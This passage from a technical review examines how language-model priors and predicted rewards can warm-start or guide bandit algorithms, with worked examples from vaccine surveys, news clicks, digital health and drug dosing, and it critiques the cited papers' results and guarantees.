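Bayley and colleagues also replaced answers with random choices. Replacing up to 70% of the vaccine answers never made the warm start clearly worse than a cold start, and they conclude that bandits tolerate random errors better than flipped preferences. But with two options, half of the random replacements match the original answer, so replacing 70% is the same as flipping 35%, and flipping at that level did no harm either.

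A language model's own mistakes are a better guide to practice than artificial ones. The next table shows how much 10,000 undamaged choices reduced regret, with 95% intervals, on the vaccine survey and two others. In one of the others, 1,714 Americans chose which of two immigrants to admit, and in the other, about 2,100 chose among holiday destinations.

| Model | Vaccines | Immigration | Travel |
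|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11.5% ± 0.8 | 0.5% ± 1.6 | 3.8% ± 0.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9.5% ± 1.2 | 0.0% ± 2.2 | 2.6% ± 0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.6% ± 1.0 | −1.4% ± 2.9 | 0.8% ± 0.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7.1% ± 1.2 | 0.2% ± 2.1 | −2.5% ± 2.6 |

So the large gains are specific to the vaccine survey. On immigration, no model has a measurable effect. Bayley and colleagues present Qwen on travel as a case where an undamaged prior does harm. The interval in the table just reaches zero, but the loss was clearer with 1,000 simulated choices (1.4% ± 1.0) and with 3,000 (2.4% ± 1.9). These losses are much smaller than those caused by heavy flipping.

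More worrying for anyone planning to validate a model once and then rely on it, the results changed between versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo. With 1,000 simulated choices, answers collected in early 2025 cut regret by 17.6% on vaccines and 13.0% on immigration. Answers collected that autumn, under the same model name, cut it by 7.2% and 0.9%. (With 10,000 vaccine choices, the published figures for the two versions are identical to the last digit, which looks like a copying error.)

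### Predicting the rewards of arms nobody played

A warm start uses the language model only before the real users arrive. Pershin, Golovanov and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Gated LLM Pseudo-Observations for Online Contextual Bandits*, keep consulting it. After each round, the model predicts what the unplayed arms would have earned, and LinUCB treats each prediction as a pseudo-observation, a reward with a weight $w$ below 1:

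$$A_a \leftarrow A_a + w\,xx^\top, \qquad b_a \leftarrow b_a + w\,\hat r_a\,x$$

Here $x$ describes the situation, $\hat r_a$ is the predicted reward of arm $a$, and $A_a^{-1}b_a$ gives the arm's estimated coefficients. As $A_a$ grows, the bonus for exploring that arm shrinks. The weight can depend on how accurate the model has recently been on arms that the bandit did play. Before each reward arrives, the model predicts it, and a running average $E_t$ tracks the squared error:

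$$w_t = \lambda\, e^{-\eta E_t}, \qquad E_t = \beta E_{t-1} + (1-\beta)(\hat r_t - r_t)^2$$

With $\lambda = 0.3$, $\eta = 10$ and an average error of 0.06, the weight is 0.16, so about six predictions count as much as one real reward.

Pershin and colleagues tested whether a prior from GPT-4o-mini saves real trials, using MIND, a log of what real people clicked on a Microsoft news site. They ran each method once, for 100 rounds. In each round, the bandit picked one of five articles and earned a reward of 1 if it was the one the reader had clicked.

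| Method | Regret after 100 rounds |
|---|---|
| LinUCB alone | 32 |
| Task-specific prompt, constant weight of 0.1 | 26 |
| Task-specific prompt, weight based on accuracy | 33 |
| Generic prompt, constant weight of 0.1 | 35 |

The task-specific prompt listed the reader's ten most recent articles and requested the probability of a click on each candidate. It cut regret by 19%, but only with a constant weight. Basing the weight on accuracy, the feature named in the paper's title, eliminated the gain. The generic prompt requested the reward each unplayed arm would have produced, and the model gave noncommittal estimates between 0.2 and 0.5. Only about 38% of rounds included a clicked article, so the average candidate had a click rate near 0.08. The generic prompt's estimates for unplayed articles were therefore several times too high.

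None of these differences is well established. If 38 of the 100 rounds had a clicked article, choosing at random would miss about 30 of them, so LinUCB alone had learned nothing useful yet. The best variant got about six more clicks than LinUCB, while a random chooser's total would typically vary by two or three clicks by chance. The 19% difference is promising, but it comes from one run.

Pershin and colleagues report that the accuracy-based weight fell below 0.02, and they think it failed because this left a useful model with almost no influence. But their formula gives weights between 0.13 and 0.18 for the errors they report (0.05 to 0.08), which is more than the constant 0.1. The accuracy-based version may therefore have relied on the model too much.

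A more basic problem with the formula is that when rewards are yes or no, the squared error mostly measures how random the outcomes are. If a recipient replies half the time, a forecast of 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25 on every send, and with $\eta = 10$ the programme would cut the model's weight by 92% even though its forecasts were perfect. It would be fairer to compare the model's error with that of a simple forecast, such as the average reply rate so far.

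The formula also measures the model's accuracy only on the arms that the bandit plays. Suppose the model is right about the family message and far too pessimistic about the tally message. The model's weight stays high, and at a constant weight of 0.1, three hundred rounds without sending the tally message would add as much false evidence as thirty real sends. The exploration bonus that should eventually prompt a trial of the tally message also shrinks. *LLM-PriorCB* avoids this build-up by turning the model's reward estimates into a prior for each action once, then updating only the chosen action from observed rewards. *LLM-Derived Priors for Thompson Sampling in Cold-Start Comment Recommendation* (2026) likewise converts the text of new comments into Beta priors, for a live system in which many comments have little or no feedback.

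In the second test, the bandit decided whether to eat mushrooms from a standard dataset. The reward for eating a mushroom was 5 if it was edible and −35 if it was poisonous, and the reward for leaving it was 0 if it was edible and 5 if it was poisonous. GPT-4o-mini's reward predictions for the same action jumped between −35 and 5. Regret rose from 265 without the model to 295 with the generic prompt, and to 365 when the prompt history included the mushrooms' features. Eating one poisonous mushroom adds 40 to regret, so the 11% increase amounts to less than one extra mistake and the 38% increase to two and a half. Pershin and colleagues did not try asking the model directly whether a mushroom was safe. It may well have had the relevant knowledge, since one of the features was a foul smell.

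### Generated patients in digital health

Albers, de Groot and colleagues (2025), in *Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?*, come closest to measuring how many real trials a language model can replace. They started from four earlier studies with real participants, three on quitting smoking and one on mental well-being. Depending on the study, the system chose a persuasive strategy, a preparatory activity, a coping challenge, or whether to add feedback from a person. Each choice could change the user's state, such as their confidence, and so affect later rewards.

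Albers and colleagues used five models with public weights, from Llama 3.2 3B to Llama 3.3 70B, to predict the reward and next state when a user in a given state receives a given action. They learned a policy from 500 such predictions per action and tested it in simulators they built from the real records, not on patients.

Llama 3.3 70B's policy for adding human feedback was almost as good as the best one in the simulator. No other combination of model and study came that close. For the coping challenges, it was the only model whose policy beat one that ignored users' predicted responses. All the policies beat the lowest baseline in each study, but in two studies that baseline was the worst possible policy. Albers and colleagues also had people make the same predictions, and the people did about as well as the best models. The remaining gap probably reflects how hard it is for both people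 and models to predict what someone else will do.

Between 40 and 200 real samples per action were enough to estimate rewards and next states more accurately than any model or human rater. The models' estimates barely improved beyond about 200 generated samples per action. The 29 recipients in Lauffenburger and colleagues' trial got a total of about 28 messages a day. A programme of that size that rotated three messages would send each one 40 times in about four days and 200 times in about three weeks.

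That conversion is rough. The real samples came from the same records that defined the right answer, which makes them look more useful than they are, while repeated messages to 29 people carry less information than messages to hundreds of different people. Still, the conversion suggests that a prior saves days or weeks of learning when messages are harmless and replies are quick. A prior is more valuable when rewards take months to arrive.

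Adding a few real examples to the prompt improved the predictions of users' next states but had mixed effects on the policies. Albers and colleagues could not try this with the mental well-being data because they lacked ethical approval to move the records to the server that ran the models. A health programme could easily face the same restriction.

A language model can also help a bandit without supplying its prior. In *Combining LLM decision and RL action selection to improve RL policy* (Karine and Marlin, 2025), Thompson sampling starts from a vague prior centred at zero and chooses a message that encourages walking. When the user has written something like "I twisted my ankle", a language model decides whether to hold the message back. In one setting, the median total reward over a simulated study of up to 50 days was 920 with this filter and 623 without it.

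All the participants were simulated, with ten runs per setting. The simulator generated a complaint when the user became unable to walk, and it penalised messages sent during that time. Only the language model received the complaint, so the comparison mainly measures the value of that information, and a button for reporting that the user can't walk might have worked as well. The filter is still a sensible way to use text that a numerical bandit cannot process, and the bandit still estimates the rewards.

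### What does a wrong prior cost?

Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, compare Thompson sampling under a wrong prior $P'$ with Thompson sampling under the distribution $P$ from which the true rewards come. The difference in expected total reward is at most

$$2H^2 \cdot \mathrm{TV}(P, P') \cdot B$$

$H$ is the number of rounds and $B$ is the largest possible gap between the arms' mean rewards. $\mathrm{TV}$, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two priors assign to the same event. $H$ is squared because a wrong prior can change the choice in any round, and each changed choice affects what the algorithm learns afterwards.

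Simchowitz and colleagues describe this as graceful degradation and prove that no general bound can be tighter by more than a constant factor. But a programme can lose at most 300 replies over 300 sends, and the bound is lower than that only if the total variation distance is below 1/600. An elicited prior will hardly ever be that close.

An example from Cai and colleagues shows how much harm a badly wrong prior can do. In a version for the reminder programme, the familiar messages have a known reply rate of one half, and a new message has a fair chance of reaching three quarters. The prior puts the probability of that higher rate at only $1/T^2$, where $T$ is the number of sends, or 1 in 90,000 for 300 sends. The chance that Thompson sampling ever tries the new message is then at most about 1 in 300. If the new message is better, the programme loses about 75 replies. Because the prior in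 this example becomes more extreme as the run gets longer, the loss per send never shrinks.

Upper confidence bound algorithms can fail in a similar way. *Warm-starting Contextual Bandits* (2019) analyses a version of UCB1 that pools $n_s$ misleading warm-start examples with real feedback. If $\Delta$ is the gap between two actions, regret over a long enough run can be of the order of $\Delta\, e^{\Delta^2 n_s/16}$. The exponential arises because the exploration bonus grows slowly with the number of rounds. More simulated respondents therefore make a biased warm start worse. With a gap of 0.2, increasing the number of examples from 1,000 to 10,000 raises the exponent from 2.5 to 25, and $e^{25}$ is about 70 billion.

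Discounting old evidence limits this kind of damage. *ParetoBandit* (2026), a system that routes requests among language models, effectively uses only about the last 333 steps of evidence. Its warm-up priors cut regret by 9% to 37%, though the smallest reduction could have been chance. They also made very bad runs rarer. These gains depend on the prior being broadly correct.

For LinUCB, Bayley and colleagues gather the whole effect of a wrong prior into one number:

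$$B_0 = \sqrt{(\theta_0 - \theta^*)^\top A_0\,(\theta_0 - \theta^*)}$$

The prior centres are $\theta_0$, the true coefficients are $\theta^*$, and $A_0$ measures how much simulated data supports the prior in each direction. The regret bound grows in proportion to $B_0$ plus a term for sampling noise. With a single coefficient, $B_0$ is roughly the distance between $\theta_0$ and $\theta^*$ times the square root of the number of simulated records. If that distance is 0.4, $B_0$ is about 4 with 100 records and 40 with 10,000.

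A cold start has a $B_0$ equal to the size of the true coefficients, and Bayley and colleagues show that the warm start has the better bound when its $B_0$ is smaller. This test is very strict, and a warm start that fails it may still help. If the true effect is 0.2 and the programme uses 100 simulated records, the warm start passes only if the displacement is below 0.02. But by the earlier crossover formula, a prior of that weight improves the estimate at every sample size if the displacement is no more than 0.14.

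$B_0$ works better for ranking models. In all three surveys, the order of the four models by estimated $B_0$ matched their order by regret reduction, although the differences on immigration were within the noise. However, Bayley and colleagues needed coefficients fitted to the full set of real answers to calculate $B_0$, and a programme with that much data would no longer need the prior.

All of these results assume that the learner's model can represent the true rewards. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) classifies how Thompson sampling behaves with two arms when the model cannot represent them. In one case, playing either arm produces rewards that seem to confirm the belief favouring that arm. Early luck then determines which arm the algorithm settles on, and it may stay with the worse one permanently.

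### What must the learner know about the bias?

Cheung and Lyu (2024) prove in *Leveraging (Biased) Information* that unless an algorithm has outside information about the size of the bias in earlier data, it cannot guarantee both that it will use the data when they are accurate and that it will fall back on ordinary exploration when they are not. Their theorem covers any data collected before learning starts whose averages may differ from the real ones, so it also applies to data from simulated respondents.

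The proof compares two worlds with identical prior data. Suppose a language model's simulated patients prefer the family message to the tally. Real patients share this preference in the first world but slightly prefer the tally in the second. To benefit from the simulation in the first world, an algorithm must send the tally less often than it would without the simulation. In the second world, it then receives too few replies to the tally to discover the mistake, and has more regret than an algorithm that ignored the simulation. Simulating more patients does not help, because the result holds even if the algorithm knows the simulated averages exactly.

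This doesn't contradict the guarantee that Zou and Liu take from shrinkage theory, under which a prior whose scale is chosen from the data beats having no prior. That guarantee covers estimating coefficients from data already collected, but in a bandit the prior also affects which data are collected.

Cheung and Lyu then suppose that the learner has a valid bound $V(a)$ on the difference between the simulated and real average for each arm. Their algorithm, MIN-UCB, calculates two scores per arm. The ordinary score uses only real rewards. The other pools real and simulated rewards, then adds a bonus for sampling noise and a further amount for possible bias:

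$$\frac{T_S(a)}{N_t(a) + T_S(a)}\,V(a)$$

Here $T_S(a)$ is the number of simulated rewards and $N_t(a)$ is the number of real ones. MIN-UCB keeps the lower of the two scores for each arm and plays the arm whose kept score is highest. Simulated data can therefore only lower an arm's score, which saves real trials by ruling out poor arms sooner.

Suppose the tally message has brought 2 replies from 10 real sends and 60 from 200 simulated ones. With a bonus suited to yes-or-no rewards and typical settings at round 30, the ordinary score is about 0.77. If the programme knows that the simulation is wrong by at most 0.1, the pooled score is 0.51, and MIN-UCB uses it because it is the lower of the two. If the bound is 0.4, the pooled score is 0.80, so MIN-UCB uses the ordinary score and the simulated replies have no effect. LOLA, an earlier method that Pershin and colleagues describe, also takes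 the lower of two scores, using a language model's predicted click rates. It tunes the weight of those predictions on past data instead of requiring a bound on the bias.

The simulation cannot supply the bound, and Cheung and Lyu's theorem rules out learning it safely during the run. A programme that has run earlier campaigns could have the language model predict their reply rates and measure the error, ideally with the same model version and similar patients. A programme without records of earlier campaigns would have to set the bound by judgement. If the bound is too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and if it is very high, MIN-UCB behaves like ordinary UCB and the prior saves no trials.

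## What can a prior do when an action may not be tried?

Every safeguard described so far needs some real rewards to compare with the prior. When a programme is not allowed to collect them, it has to rely on the prior itself, on old records or on a model of outcomes. How well these replace real rewards depends on why the rewards are unavailable.

### Why a reward may be off limits

*Knowledgeable Language Models as Black-Box Optimizers for Personalized Medicine* (Yao, Bastani and colleagues, 2026) deals with choosing drugs and doses for individual patients. Doctors can't give a patient one candidate after another to find the best, because some could do harm. Clinical trials compare treatments by randomising patients, but many ethicists accept this only under clinical equipoise, meaning that experts as a group are uncertain which treatment is better. Equipoise depends on the evidence and on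 expert opinion, and the narrow intervals that language models tend to give are a poor guide to either. So although a hospital that believed a model's estimate that a new drug is worse could hardly justify assigning patients to it at random, such a prior can't settle whether experts disagree. It can help the hospital decide which trial to propose.

Measuring a reward can also be too burdensome for participants. LowSalt4Life 2, a trial that Gonzalez, Abbott and colleagues (2025) describe in *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm*, uses app notifications to help people with high blood pressure eat less salt. A notification can go out when a participant arrives at a restaurant or grocery store, which the team expected to happen two to four times a week. The outcome of interest is whether the participant then chooses low-salt food, but the team decided that asking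 each time would be too much of a burden. Instead, the algorithm gets a reward of 1 if the participant opens the app within 30 minutes. Gonzalez and colleagues point out that someone who has learned to choose low-salt food may stop opening the app, and the algorithm may then send too few reminders. The trial's algorithm doesn't use a language model, but a language model's prior for this reward would have the same flaw, because it would be a prior about opening the app rather than choosing low-salt food.

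Privacy and consent restrict the use of rewards already collected, such as the records that Albers and colleagues could not move to another server. In the reminder programme, agreeing to receive texts does not mean agreeing to let a company's language model read one's clinic notes. Daily predictions from individual records would raise this problem, but asking once for a prior, with only a general description of the patients, avoids it.

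Giving feedback can also harm the people who provide it. To train a system to refuse or filter violent and abusive text, a company needs judgements of such text, and reading it for hours a day can distress the workers who judge it. A language model can do much of this work instead. It reads two responses and a written principle, such as a preference for the less harmful response, and picks the one that fits the principle better. A reward model trained on many of these choices learns to score new responses, and the company trains its system to earn high scores. People can still label a small sample to check how often the language model agrees with them, whereas a dangerous drug can't be given even to a small sample of patients to check a model's predictions.

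### An arm that stays at its prior

Suppose an ethics committee forbids the family message because a relative who sees it on the recipient's phone could learn of the illness. The message's Beta(6,4) prior never changes, so the estimated reply rate stays at 0.6 although the true rate is 0.4. If the committee later weighs the risk of exposure against the benefit, it will be using an estimate based on no patient replies.

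A softer rule might forbid experiments but allow whichever action currently looks best. This would correct estimates that are too high, but not those that are too low. If the plain message is known to have a reply rate of 0.3, the programme sends the family message, which has an estimated rate of 0.6. After 30 sends with 12 replies, that estimate falls to 0.45. But the programme would never send the tally message from the earlier example, because its estimate is a pessimistic 0.2, so nobody would discover the mistake. With drugs, the treatments patients try first under such a rule would disproportionately be the ones the language model overrates.

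### What old records can supply

Records of past decisions can replace some trials, provided that every action had some chance of being taken for every kind of case. This condition is called positivity. The chance of taking action $a$ for a case with features $x$ is called the propensity, $e_a(x)$.

Suppose nurses used to choose the messages. Of 200 patients, 100 took their medicine regularly and would reply to the tally message 70% of the time. The other 100 took it irregularly and would reply 30% of the time, so the average over all patients is 50%. The nurses sent the tally to 90 regular patients and 10 irregular ones. Their reply rate is 66%, which is too high because regular patients are overrepresented. Inverse propensity weighting corrects this by counting each recipient $1/e_a(x)$ times. Each regular recipient counts 1.1 times and each irregular one counts ten times, which brings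 the estimate back to 50%.

The correction makes the estimate noisier because ten irregular patients now represent a hundred. The 100 recipients carry about as much information as 36 equally weighted ones would. If the nurses had never sent the tally to irregular patients, the weight would be one divided by zero, and the records would not show how those patients respond to it. A prior could supply an estimate for them, but that estimate would rest on the prior alone.

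Weighting also corrects only for what the records contain. Suppose that half of the patients are eager and reply to any message 70% of the time, while the rest reply 30% of the time. Nurses can tell from phone calls who is eager, and they send the tally to 80% of the eager patients and 20% of the others. Everyone else gets the plain message. The tally then has a reply rate of 62% and the plain message 38%, although the choice of message has no effect on replies. This bias is called unmeasured confounding. If nobody recorded who was eager, weighting by age, sex or past adherence will not reliably remove the false advantage of 24 points, and more records will only make it look more certain.

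Randomisation avoids both problems. During the first two months of LowSalt4Life 2, the app has an 80% chance of sending a notification whenever a participant in the relevant group arrives at a shop or restaurant. Everyone in that group therefore has a known chance of getting a notification or not, and no hidden trait can affect which happens. Randomisation is possible here because a notification does little harm.

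### From clinical notes to a bandit

Where randomisation isn't possible, a programme can try to predict from old records what would have happened under each action. *Prior-informed optimization of treatment recommendation via bandit algorithms* (Nessari and Bozorgi-Amiri, 2025) does this for chemotherapy after surgery for stage III colon cancer. Only the first of the system's four stages uses a language model.

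That stage turns clinical notes into a table. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 is given three to five worked examples and fills in fields for each patient's history, condition, treatment and outcome. It got 93.2% of the fields right, compared with 82.7% for Llama 3.1 8B. The test used only 25 notes, so the figure is rough.

Besides saving typing, a language model could turn a hidden confounder into a recorded one by extracting it from notes, such as a mention that a patient sounded eager. Extraction errors would leave part of the bias in place, however. In the example with the nurses, a model that correctly classified 93.2% of patients as eager or not, with its errors spread at random, would reduce the false advantage from 24 points to about 8.

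The next stage adds synthetic patients. Nessari and Bozorgi-Amiri use CTGAN, which trains one neural network to invent records and another to tell them from real ones. They tested the synthetic records with a separate classifier. They give its score in their abstract as 55% accuracy, but the figure is an area under the ROC curve of 0.55, which means that the classifier would rank a pair of records, one real and one synthetic, correctly 55% of the time. A score near 50% is good, because at 50% the classifier could not tell them apart at all.

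Synthetic records can be realistic without containing new information, though. Nessari and Bozorgi-Amiri added them because some combinations of treatment and outcome were scarce, but they cannot repair a failure of positivity. If no patient over 80 in the real records received a certain drug, the generator can only produce records of such patients without any evidence of how they would fare.

The third stage is a counterfactual outcome model, which predicts what would have happened under treatments that a patient did not receive. The version here, a T-learner, fits one model per treatment:

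$$m_a(x) = \mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid X = x,\ A = a\,]$$

Here $Y$ is the outcome, and the model for treatment $a$ is trained only on patients who received it, weighted by inverse propensity. Putting one patient's features into every model gives a predicted outcome for each treatment. Nessari and Bozorgi-Amiri write that the weighting increases the sample size and stops patient characteristics from confounding the treatment. But the weighting only copies existing records and adjusts only for characteristics that the first stage extracted.

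The best models used XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and were 84.3% accurate on a mixture of real and synthetic patients. The test compared each prediction with the outcome of the treatment on that patient's record. It could not check the counterfactual predictions, because no record contains the outcomes of other treatments. This matters for one of the hospital's options, a locally directed therapy added later for patients whose tumours have a mutation in the KRAS gene. If nobody else received it, its model was trained on no patients without the mutation, but it will still return a prediction for one.

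In the last stage, a bandit chooses treatments for new patients. For LinUCB, past cases set the starting values:

$$A_a = \lambda_a I + \sum_{i \in D_{\text{prior}}} \phi(x_i,a)\,\phi(x_i,a)^\top, \qquad b_a = \sum_{i \in D_{\text{prior}}} r_i\,\phi(x_i,a)$$

$D_{\text{prior}}$ is a selected set of historical cases, $r_i$ is the outcome of case $i$, $\phi$ lists the features, and $\lambda_a$ is a small stabilising constant. The starting coefficients are $A_a^{-1}b_a$. With a single constant feature, $\lambda_a = 1$ and 20 past patients of whom 12 did well, $A_a$ is 21 and $b_a$ is 12. The treatment starts with an estimated reward of 0.57, and its exploration bonus is 22% of what it would be without the past cases. (The sums should include only patients who received treatment $a$. The printed formula does not say so, and read literally it credits every treatment with every outcome.)

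Each historical case thus counts as much as a new patient. This is a power prior with $a_0 = 1$, and it does not account for confounding or for changes in care since the records were made.

### Does the colon cancer result support the prior?

Nessari and Bozorgi-Amiri compared six algorithms. KernelUCB predicts a new patient's results from those of similar earlier patients, so it can capture nonlinear relationships that LinUCB's linear model misses. The table gives the average reward for each algorithm.

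| Algorithm | After 1,000 rounds | After 5,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| KernelUCB | 0.56 | 0.60–0.61 |
| NeuralBandit (a neural network) | 0.53 | 0.56–0.57 |
| LinUCB | 0.36 | 0.35–0.36 |
| UCB without patient features | 0.26 | 0.25–0.26 |
| Best arm so far, with 20% random choices | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Random choice | 0.20 | 0.20 |

No patients took part. CTGAN generated the cases and the XGBoost models supplied the rewards, so the table shows how well each algorithm learned what those models predict. If doctors gave one drug mainly to healthier patients and the notes do not record the difference in health, the models will overrate the drug. A bandit will then learn to recommend it and score highly. KernelUCB's lead over LinUCB shows mainly that the predictions are not linear, as expected from models built on decision trees. Nessari and Bozorgi-Amiri acknowledge that the evaluation was entirely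 simulated and call for a clinical study before anyone uses the system.

The experiment also does not isolate the effect of the prior, because it includes no run without one. It is unclear whether the reported runs used the prior at all. The printed algorithms start from a zero vector, an empty dataset or random network weights. In tuning runs, KernelUCB chose almost at random for the first 20 rounds, and its average reward sometimes dipped to about 0.16, below that of random choice. A bandit that had already learned from relevant historical cases should have started better.

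The survey by Chen and colleagues describes the prior differently, with the predicted treatment effects serving as prior rewards for the bandit. One item in Nessari and Bozorgi-Amiri's list of contributions supports that reading, since it mentions initialising the bandits with knowledge from the counterfactual models. But in their equations, the starting values come from historical cases, and the outcome models supply the rewards during the simulation.

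The choice between using past outcomes alone and adding predicted ones matters most for a treatment that nobody has tried. With past outcomes alone, $A_a$ stays at $\lambda_a I$ for that treatment, which correctly represents ignorance. Predicted outcomes would add terms to $A_a$ that the bandit could not distinguish from data. Either way, the language model only extracts facts from notes and contributes no beliefs about which drugs work. The system therefore provides evidence about how well language models extract facts, but hardly any about their use as a source of reward priors.

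### LIBRA: taking a language model's advice

*LIBRA* (Cao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model's medical knowledge to recommend actions rather than to predict rewards. For each patient, the algorithm chooses a treatment and a feasible change in habits, such as a better diet or more exercise. A bandit proposes a combination by the usual optimistic rule. If the confidence interval for the combination's reward is wider than a threshold $\Delta$, LIBRA queries the language model and follows its recommendation. Otherwise it follows the bandit.

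Suppose the expected reward of the language model's advice is never more than $\eta$ below the best available. Cao and colleagues give this bound on regret over $T$ patients:

$$R(T) \le \max\left\{1, \frac{\eta}{\Delta}\right\} \cdot \min\{\Delta T,\ B(T)\}$$

$B(T)$ is the bound for the bandit alone and grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$. With a reliable model, say $\eta = 0.02$, and a threshold of 0.02, regret over 300 patients is at most 6, even if the bandit has learned almost nothing. If the model is unreliable, with $\eta = 0.4$, a threshold of 0.4 keeps the bound no higher than the bandit's. But if the threshold stays at 0.02, the first factor is 20, and over a long run the bound becomes 20 times the bandit's.

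According to the abstract, LIBRA never performs worse than a pure bandit, even with an unreliable language model. Cao and colleagues explain later in the paper that this holds only if the threshold is at least as large as the model's error. A programme would therefore have to know roughly how bad the model's advice can be. Cheung and Lyu proved that a learner needs this kind of outside information about biased data.

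Cao and colleagues also state that LIBRA consults the language model only about $\log^2 T$ times, but the algorithm as printed seems to need a further condition for this. Suppose the tally message has a reply rate of 0.6 and the family message 0.4, and the language model always recommends the family message. LIBRA never sends the tally message, so the interval for its reply rate never narrows. The bandit keeps proposing the tally message because an optimistic rule favours an arm that might be very good. Each time, the wide interval triggers another consultation, and LIBRA sends the family message again. The consultations never end, and the programme loses 60 replies in every 300 sends, which eventually exceeds any bound that grows as $\sqrt{T}$. The guarantees would hold if the advice also led to enough trials of the arms whose reply rates are uncertain. Without those trials, an untried arm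 is as much a problem for LIBRA as for a fixed prior.

The main experiment concerned blood pressure in people with type 2 diabetes. Cao and colleagues took records from ACCORD, a large clinical trial, and fitted one linear regression to 114 patients on beta-blockers and another to 63 on a combination of three drugs. They used these regressions to calculate the rewards for 500 simulated visits. The language model was GPT-3.5 Turbo. The table shows how far the average blood pressure at the next visit was below 170 mmHg, a fixed reference value rather than the patients' starting blood pressure.

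| Method | Average below 170 mmHg |
|---|---|
| LinUCB, treatment only | 44.5 |
| Language model only | 45.8 |
| Bandit with changes in habits | 48.3 |
| LIBRA | 51.1 |

The fairest comparison is between the last two rows, since LinUCB cannot recommend changes in habits. LIBRA did better by 2.9 mmHg. The language model favored exercise over diet, but in the regressions diet was associated with a difference in blood pressure two to four times as large, and LIBRA learned to recommend mainly changes in diet. However, the simulator treats these associations as the effects of changing a patient's habits. The recommended change in diet was also about 2.5 standard deviations, enough to move an average patient to around the healthiest 1%. Tests with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 showed the same overall pattern, and the newer models' own advice had lower regret.

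LIBRA does not check whether the language model's advice is safe. It follows that advice when the bandit is most uncertain, which in a hospital is when a mistake would be hardest to foresee.

### LEON: staying close to past treatments

Yao and colleagues try to limit a different risk. Their method, LEON, searches for the best treatment for one patient by consulting a surrogate, a model of outcomes that may come from a different group of patients. A search that trusts the surrogate completely will tend to find treatments that it wrongly rates highly. LEON therefore scores each candidate treatment $x$ for a patient $z$ by

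$$\mu\left[\hat f(x;z) + \lambda\, h(x)\right]$$

Here $\hat f$ is the surrogate's prediction. The critic $h$ is a neural network trained to distinguish past treatments from newly proposed ones, and it gives higher values to treatments that resemble past ones. The weight $\lambda$ rises when the proposals drift too far from past practice. Suppose a common dose has a predicted benefit of 0.60 and a critic value of 0.5, while an unusual dose has 0.75 and 0.1. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the unusual dose scores higher, 0.77 to 0.70. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the common dose scores higher, 0.85 to 0.80.

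To propose candidate treatments, the language model first consults medical textbooks, databases and a specialised medical model, and writes a summary of what is known, which goes into all later prompts. It then suggests treatments in batches of 32, receiving the scores for each batch before suggesting the next. The factor $\mu$ is higher when the model concentrates its proposals on treatments that score well. Since $\mu$ multiplies every score in a batch equally, it affects only comparisons between batches.

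With GPT-4o-mini, LEON had an average rank of 1.2 among 11 methods on five tasks, each with 100 test patients. On warfarin dosing it tied with a standard optimiser, and on HIV treatment its lead was within the margin of error. In predicting adverse drug reactions, always giving the most common answer did far better than LEON. The cancer results, measured as the average number of months until the next treatment or death, look more impressive.

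| Treatment chosen by | Breast cancer | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's own doctors | 29.7 | 21.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 65.2 | 24.1 |
| Genetic algorithm | 69.9 | 27.5 |
| Simulated annealing | 66.6 | 29.3 |
| LEON | 72.4 | 32.7 |

These months are predictions from another model, which Yao and colleagues fitted to patients from the target group and treated as the truth. Gradient ascent, a search method with no medical knowledge, appears to beat the breast cancer patients' doctors by almost three years. Much more likely, the fitted model is wrong about some treatments, perhaps because of confounding. LEON may well search better than the other methods when the surrogate is imperfect, but the table is not evidence that its treatments are better than the doctors' choices.

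The critic uses data on treatments but not on the patients who received them. This protects the privacy of past patients because LEON does not need their records, although the new patient's details still go into the language model's prompts. It also means the critic cannot check positivity. For example, the critic would give a high value to a dose common among adults even if the new patient were a child and no child had ever received that dose.

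### Exploring within a safety limit

Sometimes an action is dangerous only in large amounts, and a programme can start with a little. Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *Safety by Design*, study this for drug doses. Each dose brings a reward, such as a clinical benefit, and a cost, such as toxicity. Their algorithm uses an optimistic estimate of the reward, to encourage exploration, and a pessimistic estimate of the cost. It considers a dose $\alpha$ safe for a patient with features $x$ if

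$$g(\alpha)\left(c(x) + \kappa\sqrt{2\log(1/\delta)}\right) \le \tau$$

The dose-response curve $g$ rises from 0 at no dose to 1 at the full dose, $c(x)$ is the patient's average cost at the full dose, and $\kappa$ limits the size of random variation. A safe dose keeps the cost below $\tau$ with probability at least $1-\delta$.

Suppose the limit is 1, the accepted risk is 5% and $\kappa$ is 0.3, which makes the margin for random variation 0.73. A patient whose average cost at the full dose is 0.8 would be below the limit on average, but if the variation is normal with a standard deviation of 0.3, about one such patient in four would exceed it. The stricter rule allows only doses with a response of up to 1/(0.8 + 0.73), or 65% of the maximum. For the first patient, $c(x)$ is unknown. If earlier studies show that no patient's average cost exceeds 2, a response of up to 37% is safe, and the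 results from such doses help the algorithm estimate the cost for later patients.

A language model's prior is well suited to this algorithm's reward estimates, where an error may give patients less effective doses but does not break the cost limit. An error in the cost estimates can injure someone. If a language model put the average cost at 0.2 and the programme used that figure, the rule would allow the full dose, and the risk for the patient in the example would rise from at most 5% to about 25%. Narrow cost priors are especially dangerous because they shrink the interval from which the algorithm takes its pessimistic estimate. Dragazis and Pacchiano use one shared matrix to measure the uncertainty of both estimates, so simulated patients added to help with rewards would also make the cost estimates appear more certain than they are. A programme using a prior would need separate matrices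 for rewards and costs.

The language model can still contribute to safety if its warnings can only lower the permitted dose. A false warning then sacrifices some benefit, while a missed one leaves the original limit in place. LIBRA could use the same limit to filter the language model's advice, following it only if it falls within the safe set.

All this depends on small doses being informative about large ones, and on someone observing the harm. Neither holds for the family message. It cannot be sent in a smaller dose, and the programme would probably never hear that a relative had learned of someone's illness. The programme could ask recipients whether their families know about the illness, and send the message only to those who say yes and agree to receive it. Their replies would update the Beta(6,4) prior, but only for people like them. For everyone else, the estimate would still depend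 on the language model, or on the assumption that patients who keep their illness private respond in the same way.

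## How are language model rewards used in tasks with many steps?

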